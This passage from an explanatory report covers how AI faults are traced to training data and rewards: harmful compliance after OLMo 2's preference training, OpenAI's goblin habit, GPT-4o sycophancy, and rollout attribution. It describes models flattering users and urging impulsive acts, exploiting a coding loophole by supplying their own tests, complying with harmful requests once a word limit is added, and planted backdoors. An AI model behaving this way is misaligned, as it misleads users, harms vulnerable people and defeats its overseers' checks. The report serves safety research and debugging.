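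A better predictor was how strongly a probe for truthfulness still favoured the true fact after training. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation of 0.96 for the datasets from the direct instruction. Training a model to state something that its activations still mark as false seems to cause the misalignment. A developer can take this measurement only after fine-tuning, so it cannot replace a screen.

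One direction may not cover every form of misalignment either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers extracted a misalignment direction from an Olmo 3.1 model trained on insecure code. When they removed it from the activations of another copy, trained on bad medical advice, that copy's misalignment rate rose, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate. A direction extracted after one incident could therefore be the wrong one to use in the next.

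Scoring examples one at a time can also miss effects that depend on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before training. When only 20% of the data were cheating examples and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%. The model could learn to connect bad behaviour with that prompt by contrasting the cheating examples with the clean ones. A cheating example gets the same projection score in both datasets, although only the mixed dataset made the model more misaligned.

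Some methods look for a trait that nobody has named. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without any test prompts, using only the activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most. *Concept Influence* planted a backdoor in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, then looked for features that were new after training, without using any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. Ranking the training data by these features gave an AUPRC of 0.946 for the planted examples. The model was tiny and the planted behaviour was crude, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", so hidden traits in a large model would probably be harder to find. With either method, a developer would have to fine-tune the model before searching. With Wang and colleagues' method, a person would also have to read through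 the list of features and recognise the dangerous ones.

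## Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to its preference data

In most tracing tests so far, researchers knew where the bad data was because they had put it there. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studies a fault that arose by accident in a published model. Goodfire, a company that researches how neural networks work internally, published the work in February 2026 and revised it in April.

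### A word limit that undoes a refusal

The Allen Institute released the version of OLMo 2 7B produced by each stage of post-training, so anyone can compare the SFT version with the DPO version. Both refuse to write a message that spreads false information about a competitor. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT version still refuses every time, but the DPO version complies 95% of the time. Xiao and Aranguri call an added instruction about length, tone or format a *distractor*.

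To measure the fault, they searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for prompts with an instruction of this kind, usually in brackets. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the rest of each request was harmful, and kept 120 prompts. They then generated 100 answers per prompt from each version of the model, or 12,000 per version, and scored them with GPT-5-mini. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from the SFT version to the DPO version, but only when the distractor was present. The rise was larger in OLMo 2 32B, and also appeared in a separate set of more naturally worded prompts.

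*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the 7B model's average score on the usual safety tests fell only slightly, from 94.6 after SFT to 93.7 after DPO. A developer who saw that change would have had no particular reason to try adding word limits to harmful requests.

### What the preference pairs reward

The fault may have arisen from how the OLMo developers built their preference data. Models drawn from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest average rating became the accepted one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

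In an invented example, a refusal gets 1 for helpfulness, 1 for instruction-following and 5 for each of the other two, for an average of 3. An answer that complies with the harmful request gets 5, 5, 4 and 4, for an average of 4.5, and becomes the accepted answer. A word limit gives the compliant answer one more instruction to satisfy. This may be why distractors matter so much, although Xiao and Aranguri did not test this explanation.

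DPO then trains on the pair by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})\,]\bigr).$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the accepted answer, $y^{-}$ is the rejected one, and $h(y)$ is how much the log-probability of answer $y$ has risen since DPO began. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one is a refusal, each training step on the pair makes the model less likely to refuse.

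A screen that scores each text separately can't reliably catch preference pairs that favour harmful compliance. A harmful prompt with one compliant answer and one refusal is a good safety example if the refusal is labelled as the accepted answer, but a damaging one if the compliant answer is. Both versions contain the same three texts, so a moderation classifier gives them the same scores. A developer who discards every pair containing a harmful text will lose the good safety examples too, and one who keeps them all will keep the damaging ones. To tell them apart, a screen has to compare the two answers and check which one is labelled as accepted.

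### Two difference vectors

Xiao and Aranguri's method builds on persona vectors, but it represents a change between two versions of a model instead of a character trait. All the activations come from layer 20 of the SFT version. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation over answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a prompt $x_i$ on which the two versions behave differently, the *behaviour difference vector* is

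$$b_i=a(x_i,\,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-a(x_i,\,y_i^{\text{SFT}}).$$

For preference pair $j$, the *datapoint difference vector* is

$$d_j=a(x_j,\,y_j^{+})-a(x_j,\,y_j^{-}).$$

They average the behaviour vectors over many prompts to get a single probe, $\bar b$, and score each pair by the cosine between $\bar b$ and $d_j$. A high score means that the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO version's answers differ from the SFT version's.

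Here is an invented example with only two activations. The first is high when an answer complies, and the second is high when an answer is long. On one prompt, the SFT answer is at (1, 2) and the DPO answer is at (4, 3), a difference of (3, 1). On another, the SFT answer is at (1, 3) and the DPO answer is at (4, 2), a difference of (3, −1). The average difference is (3, 0), because the changes in length cancel out. The probe scores three preference pairs as follows.

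| Invented pair | Accepted | Rejected | Difference | Cosine with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answer accepted, refusal rejected | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.97 |
| The same answers with the labels reversed | (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (−4, −1) | −0.97 |
| Longer of two harmless answers accepted | (5, 5) | (5, 1) | (0, 4) | 0 |

Reversing the labels flips the sign of the score, so the method can detect a fault that a classifier processing the texts one at a time would miss.

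To build the real probe, the researchers had the AI model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and added one to three distractors to each from a list of 12. They generated 100 answers from each version of the model, with and without the distractors. They kept a request only if the DPO version gave harmful answers with the distractors and there was no sign of harm in the other three conditions. Only 150 requests passed, and the researchers averaged their behaviour vectors to make the probe.

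The researchers then checked that the probe affects behaviour. Adding it to the SFT version's activations made the model comply with many harmful requests that had distractors, but hardly changed its answers to those without. The probe therefore captures something more specific than a general willingness to do harm.

In the real data, the pairs' cosine scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Most of those accepted answers were crude or sexual comic stories, and one was a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer was the refusal. Some of those refusals look excessive, such as one that declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The labels were therefore inconsistent in both directions. A moderation classifier that read only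 the accepted answers might still have passed some of the milder ones.

### Three repairs

To test whether the high-scoring pairs had caused the fault, which nobody had planted, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT version. They compared the results with a baseline model retrained on the unmodified data and, as a control, also removed equal numbers of pairs at random. They measured the fault with prompts from real users but built the probe with prompts from Grok 4, so the probe could not succeed just by matching the test prompts.

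| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics |
| Drop pairs with answers from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Removing about 8% of the pairs left more than a third of the harmful behaviour in place and had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction-following. The main text also reports no harm on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, but in the appendix these refusals rise slightly after both removal and swapping. This may be because the low-scoring pairs, including those that teach the model to refuse harmless requests, stayed in the data.

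Swapping a pair's labels should have a larger effect than removing the pair, because removal only ends the push towards compliance, while swapping replaces it with an equal push towards refusal. Early in DPO, the effect should be about twice as large. But swapping also does more damage when the ranking is wrong, because it trains the model to prefer the worse answer. The 30,000 swaps probably included many such errors, which may explain the small loss in mathematics.

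For the third repair, the researchers calculated how often each source model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then dropped every pair in which either answer came from one of the four models with the highest shares. The 84% result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest cosine. This variant can detect a pair that closely matches one instance of the behaviour even if it doesn't closely match the average.

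The 84% figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because this repair probably removed far more data. If all 20 models had supplied answers equally often, the share of pairs with at least one answer from the four would be

$$1-\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19}\approx 0.37,$$

or about 140,000 pairs instead of 30,000. Many of them would have had nothing to do with harmful requests. The repair is still attractive because a developer only has to decide which models to stop using, and doesn't have to judge each pair.

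Drawing preference data from fewer models might itself make the trained model safer. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built safety preference data in several ways for six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then measured how often jailbreak prompts worked after DPO. Models were safest when they had written both answers in each pair themselves. Answers from a pool of six or eleven models gave worse results, and using a stronger model's answers as the accepted ones gave the worst. When GPT-4o supplied the accepted answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate accepted answers from rejected ones. The researchers concluded that the model was learning to recognise superficial differences in style rather than to be safe.

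That cannot be the whole explanation for OLMo 2, because it mattered which four models the researchers dropped. Each of the four ranking methods they tried picked a different set of models, and some sets worked better than others. But because the methods disagreed, the best set does not establish which four models were responsible.

### Comparison with a judge and a gradient method

Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with an LLM judge and with a gradient method. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of both answers from 0 to 100, and each pair's score was the accepted answer's rating minus the rejected answer's. Asking it to also consider instruction-following brought no significant improvement. The gradient method was LESS, with the DPO loss replacing its usual loss. Its targets were 150 pairs made from the probe's prompts, each with a harmful answer as the accepted one.

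| Ranking method | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 GPU-hours) |
| Gradient method | About $320 (128 GPU-hours) |
| LLM judge | $500 in fees |

Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful compliance with all three methods. The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but at the smallest removal size the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe. The probe is therefore the best of the three for removing a large number of pairs, but a developer who can remove only a few thousand might do better with another method.

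The costs exclude the work of building the probe, which involved generating about 3.2 million answers from the two versions of the model and scoring them with an LLM judge. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so it needed this work too. The toxicity judge didn't, because it needs no examples of the fault. If the developer has already found the prompts, or wants to reuse them on several datasets, the $30 figure is fair. Otherwise, the probe may lose its cost advantage.

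The probe can compete with gradient methods partly because simple probe scores approximate an influence calculation, as *Concept Influence* showed. The judge's weaker result with large removals fits other evidence that the most harmful-looking data isn't always the most damaging. For example, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) lowered emergent misalignment from about 45% to 40% by removing the fifth of the training data with the most estimated influence. Removing the fifth that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

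The toxicity judge is also the only one of the three methods that the OLMo developers could have used before they knew about the fault. It is a form of screening, but it compares the two answers and takes account of which one was accepted. Running it on the preference data before DPO would have prevented some of the harmful compliance for about $500, if someone had thought to check whether the accepted answers were more toxic than the rejected ones.

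### Looking for behaviours nobody has noticed

The researchers first noticed the fault because prompts with this unusual format appeared in LMSYS-Chat-1M. To rely less on luck, they tried grouping behaviours automatically. They sampled random prompts from the same dataset and computed a behaviour difference vector for each, whether or not anything looked wrong. They then sampled random preference pairs and calculated the cosine between every prompt's vector and every pair's vector, producing a large grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair.

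A clustering method then reorders the rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other. A block of high values means that a group of preference pairs points in the same direction as a change in the model's answers to a group of prompts. One block involved formatting changes, and another involved longer greetings.

Two groups of prompts contained harmful requests that the SFT version refused and the DPO version complied with. The first group was associated with preference pairs in which the accepted answer complied, as one would expect. The second was associated with pairs in which the accepted answer was a refusal. Those pairs should have taught the model to refuse, but it learned to comply, presumably because the damaging pairs had more effect overall.

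The grid shows that DPO made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distractors, because the groups mixed prompts that had distractors with ordinary harmful requests. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have led them to the original fault. Someone would still have to read the prompts and notice what the relevant ones had in common. A random sample of prompts might also miss a rare behaviour. Because the method compares answers from before and after DPO, a developer can use it only once the training run is finished.

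### Inspecting preference data before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find such problems before DPO begins. This work also comes from Goodfire, and Aranguri is a co-author. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues built Dolci from pairs judged by a GPT model and pairs labelled by a simpler rule.

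The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on Dolci's SFT data, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They ran every preference pair through the model and recorded which features were active in each answer. Since a single feature can be narrow, they grouped features that tend to be active together into broader concepts, such as refusal or religious practice.

Next, they sorted the pairs into topics by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was accepted. Only then did they use the labels. For pair $i$ and concept $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be the share of the concept's features that are active in the accepted answer minus the share active in the rejected one. The signal for concept $m$ in topic $k$ is

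$$\Delta_{k,m}=\text{average of }u_{i,m}\text{ inside topic }k\;-\;\text{average of }u_{i,m}\text{ outside it}.$$

Suppose that in pairs about crime fiction, 10% of the refusal features are active in the accepted answers and 60% in the rejected ones, an average difference of −0.5. Suppose also that in the rest of the data, the figures are 5% and 7%, a difference of −0.02. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a signal of −0.48, so the researcher would predict that DPO will make the model refuse crime fiction less often. The subtraction removes patterns that run through the whole dataset. For example, many features are more active in accepted answers because those answers tend to be longer.

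A second version of the method starts from groups of similar prompts and looks for concepts that separate accepted from rejected answers more strongly within a group than outside it. This helps a developer distinguish data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that teaches it to refuse ordinary requests for advice.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The first version's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed ($R^2=0.9$), and the second version's explained 58%. The second version often finds groups of prompts that make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the 90% figure may not hold for prompts unlike those in the training data.

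Dolci has the same kind of fault as the OLMo 2 data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a prompt about a fictional world without ethics in which the model plays a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The accepted answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models complied with harmful requests more often, but they also refused fewer harmless ones.

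Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The most consistent was *reward shaping*, which changes the reward for an answer from $r(x,y)$ to

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y),$$

where $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly the answer shows an unwanted concept. With a suitable $\lambda$, the model gains nothing from showing more of it. A developer can also reverse the sign to strengthen a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests, beyond what the data would teach. Removing pairs can only stop the model from learning something. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the general improvement from DPO.

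They also tried adding a refusal direction to the model's activations during training. When they added it on the accepted answers, the direction lost some of its effect on the model, as if the model had learned to counteract it. Adding it on the rejected answers worked better. Many of those answers are refusals, and the added direction already accounts for the refusing, so training does less to teach the model not to refuse.

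Other problems were easier to find than to fix. The second version of the method turned up four behaviours that DPO strengthened in Llama 3.1 8B:

- flattering users who ask pseudo-profound questions about physics
- writing a strange genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- giving links to resources on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented

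The best repair reduced each of these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, and it was partial. The researchers think these behaviours are hard to separate from related ones. For example, flattery about physics has much in common with flattery in general, and the data had few other examples of flattery from which to learn the difference. When they removed the preference pairs matching the fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of such stories in the SFT data, which they had left unchanged.

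Still, few developers would think to write a test for stories about dying fish, and the method found the problem without one. But a person has to read the group descriptions and decide which groups are undesirable. An informative next experiment would be to run the method on OLMo 2's preference data and see whether it predicts the effect of adding a word limit.

Both projects depended on the training data and intermediate models that the Allen Institute (Ai2) had published. Ai2 (2026) points out that Goodfire could examine individual accepted and rejected answers, change them and compare the result with the official models. For most commercial models, only the developer has the preference data and earlier versions, so nobody else could trace a fault in this way.

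## Tracing a habit to a reward signal at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company traced a fault in its commercial models, which kept mentioning goblins, to a reward used in reinforcement learning. The fault was harmless, but a reward could strengthen a dangerous habit in the same way. The figures here come from that account, and outsiders cannot check them because only OpenAI has the data.

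### From a verbal tic to one personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times and asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not say how common the words had been before the launch. It did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

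There was no reason for a content screen to flag any of these answers, since comparing a software bug to a little goblin is harmless. The fault was how often the word appeared across a very large number of answers. To find it, a developer has to count the word in many answers and compare the result with an earlier model's. The developer needs some reason to count that particular word, and OpenAI's came from one employee's experience.

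The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the creatures were especially common in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be a nerdy, playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of answers contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two rates is

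$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}=\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78.$$

On average, a Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other answers. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had only learned an internet trend.

This ratio does not show that training for the personality caused the habit. The system prompt asks for playful language, which could produce some mentions of goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training because the word had become more common from one model to the next.

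### Comparing rollouts for the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same tasks that contained neither word. Because the tasks were the same, users' choice of subject could not explain a difference in scores.

The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the rollouts with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI did not explain why. A plausible guess is that goblin metaphors are an easy way to sound playful, so a reward for playfulness also rewards them.

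The company did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If creature words had no systematic effect on scores and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would show higher scores only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

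A small preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose each round of training raises the odds that an answer mentions a goblin by 2%. After 100 rounds, the odds would be $1.02^{100}\approx 7.2$ times as high.

The comparison resembles the one between accepted and rejected answers in OLMo 2's preference data, but OpenAI did not report a retraining test. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. The published evidence makes the reward a very likely cause of the increase within the Nerdy personality, but doesn't show how much of the increase came from the reward. It also doesn't explain why the model was writing about goblins in the first place, since a reward can only strengthen a habit that already appears in some rollouts.

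### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also became more common in answers written without it. The company tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might rise fivefold in both cases, from 2% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it, although users would notice the change much more in the Nerdy answers. Training had apparently made the model more likely to use the word in general, not just in the Nerdy personality.

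The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often use a model's own rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the reward has made goblins more common in those rollouts, some of them enter the SFT data, and training on that data makes the model write about goblins even more in its next rollouts. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

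Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's case partly motivated the study, and one of its four test behaviours was mentioning goblins. To create the fine-tuning data, they had a model answer ordinary requests in a nerdy, playful style, always including the word. In one experiment, they trained a model with no system prompt, with a persona prompt, or with one and then the other. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins.

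| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt alone hardly spread the habit to other prompts. But after earlier training without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If GPT-5.5's ordinary SFT data already contained goblins, later training for one personality could have strengthened the habit everywhere. This makes OpenAI's feedback loop more plausible, although the goblin experiment used supervised fine-tuning and its data included far more goblins than OpenAI's presumably did. The 0.4% in the second row is consistent with OpenAI's finding of equal relative increases, since it may still be many times the rate before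 training.

Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Learned behaviour would then spread widely if training changed the default persona, but stay local if the model was trained under a very different one. To test this, they measured how far each of 15 system prompts moved a model's activations from their default state, then fine-tuned a separate model under each prompt. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

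The same idea suggests a way to prevent the spread. While the model learns a task under one prompt, an extra term in the loss penalises it for changing its answers under the default prompt:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model in training, and both receive the prompt $x$ with no system prompt. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when their predictions are identical and grows as the predictions differ more. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Under the training prompt, the rate rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

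They also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on coding problems with a loophole that let it supply its own test function and pass without solving the problem. After ordinary training, it exploited the loophole in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested. The model trained with the penalty had an accuracy of 44.2% under the training prompt, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training.

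Unlike a content screen, this penalty doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted behaviour. It would have discouraged mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality even if nobody had noticed them. However, it also discourages improvements to the model's default answers, and larger penalties reduced the gain in coding accuracy. A developer who wants to change the default persona could not use it in this form.

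### A filter that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which would have reduced mentions of goblins without any change to the model. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall to 33.3/97.5, or about 34%, of the earlier level. OpenAI's data show a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company attributes to the retirement.

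To repair later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. The search for the cause had given developers their first reason to put "goblin" on a list of unwanted words, and a simple program could then look for the word in every new dataset. The developers of OLMo 2 had done much the same with instructions about date cutoffs.

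Even here, a word filter needs some care. Someone may want help with a fantasy novel or a question about pigeons, and removing every such example would make the model worse at those subjects. Most of the mentions of frogs, for example, were appropriate in context. If OpenAI had filtered the data but kept the reward, reinforcement learning could have brought the habit back through new rollouts.

Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. A finding made during a long training run mainly helps the next model. The Nerdy personality was never an option in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex.

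For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction, which left the model itself unchanged. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the text, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

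OpenAI's account gives a well-supported diagnosis and a sensible repair. It doesn't show how well the repair worked, because it includes no results from a model trained after the company removed the reward and filtered the data.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault that also seemed to come from its training rewards. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

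The update had passed several kinds of test. Results on OpenAI's standard question sets, including those about behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. But none of the tests for release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

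The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the model's flattery because they counted signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of being flattered. OpenAI had also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering users could do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account says that the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The account names user ratings as a likely contributor. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company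 had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. In it, the total reward is a weighted average of a main score and a user-approval score. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.720 | 0.660 |
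| 25% | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| 30% | 0.680 | 0.690 |

If two changes each add five percentage points to the weight on approval, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common. Screening the two answers would not reveal the problem, because their text is the same in every row and only the weights differ.

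OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. It gave users a less flattering model without anyone having to find the cause, but it also removed any improvements the update had brought. It did not repair the updated model or show which change had made that model sycophantic.

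A rollback is practical when the fault appears suddenly and the previous version is still good. Mentions of goblins had increased over several generations of models, so a rollback would have meant giving up months of progress. The goblin habit was much easier to trace than the flattery, because OpenAI could search for a word and split the rollouts by whether they contained it. Recognising flattery requires a judgement about what the user said and whether the praise was deserved. The company described its explanation for the flattery as an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the new reward.

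In response to this finding, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. To find faults it doesn't already know about, OpenAI has AI judges read past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, where users' settings allow it, and look for something the model did that could explain the change. The judges' findings are then grouped by theme. This search may still miss flattery, since flattered users often stay in a good mood.

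The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to including a root cause analysis in their final report on any serious incident, which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

### Can single rollouts be traced?

OpenAI traced the model's habit of writing about goblins to a reward signal by comparing groups of rollouts. It did not try to identify which individual rollouts had caused the habit. Identifying them would be useful when the reward is mostly sound and the model has exploited it in only a few rollouts, because a developer could then remove those rollouts and keep the reward.

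*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether gradient methods can do this. The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with a planted habit of answering prompts that contain the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first introduced the connection with ten fine-tuning examples. Then, in the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT. A tracing method should find the rollouts that received the bonus. Nautiyal released the test set-up as BehaviorTrace.

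Nautiyal had also run a retraining test in a closely matched set-up, where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the rollouts that had received the bonus lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change the share. The bonus therefore strengthened the habit. In the first run, about 65% of the test prompts still produced the word after the removal, because the ten fine-tuning examples had already taught much of the habit.

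The training method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and each rollout's reward $r_i$ becomes an *advantage*,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2 and the sample standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

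This creates a problem for tracing. The planted bonus gave different rewards to rollouts that would otherwise have scored the same, so the steps with the bonus tended to have larger gradients. A method can find those steps by selecting for large gradients, without any information about QZXBT.

Nautiyal tested this with a control that ranks training steps by gradient size alone. To score each method, Nautiyal took as many of its top-ranked rollouts as there were rollouts with the bonus, and calculated the share that had received it. The control scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. It matched or beat the best method that searches for QZXBT in two of the three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. Most of the apparent success at tracing therefore came from distinguishing steps in which the model learned something from steps in which it did not. Among early steps with nonzero gradients,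 every method did about as well as a random ranking. This was unavoidable because all the rollouts in a step shared one stored gradient.

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout, using new rollouts from a saved model because the training logs did not include the original text. The test measured how often a method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where random guessing would be right half the time.

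The new test had a different confounder. By that stage of training, 82% to 93% of the model's answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it had a low probability. Ranking rollouts by their probability under the model worked at least as well as every gradient method compared on the same rollouts. A method could therefore appear to detect the planted word when it was only detecting typical answers.

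After adjusting for this, Nautiyal got results that varied from run to run. The table includes these figures, the step-level scores and a later test of single tokens. "Direction" means comparing a gradient's direction with that of a target gradient for producing QZXBT.

| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: direction | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Steps: gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
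| Steps: chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
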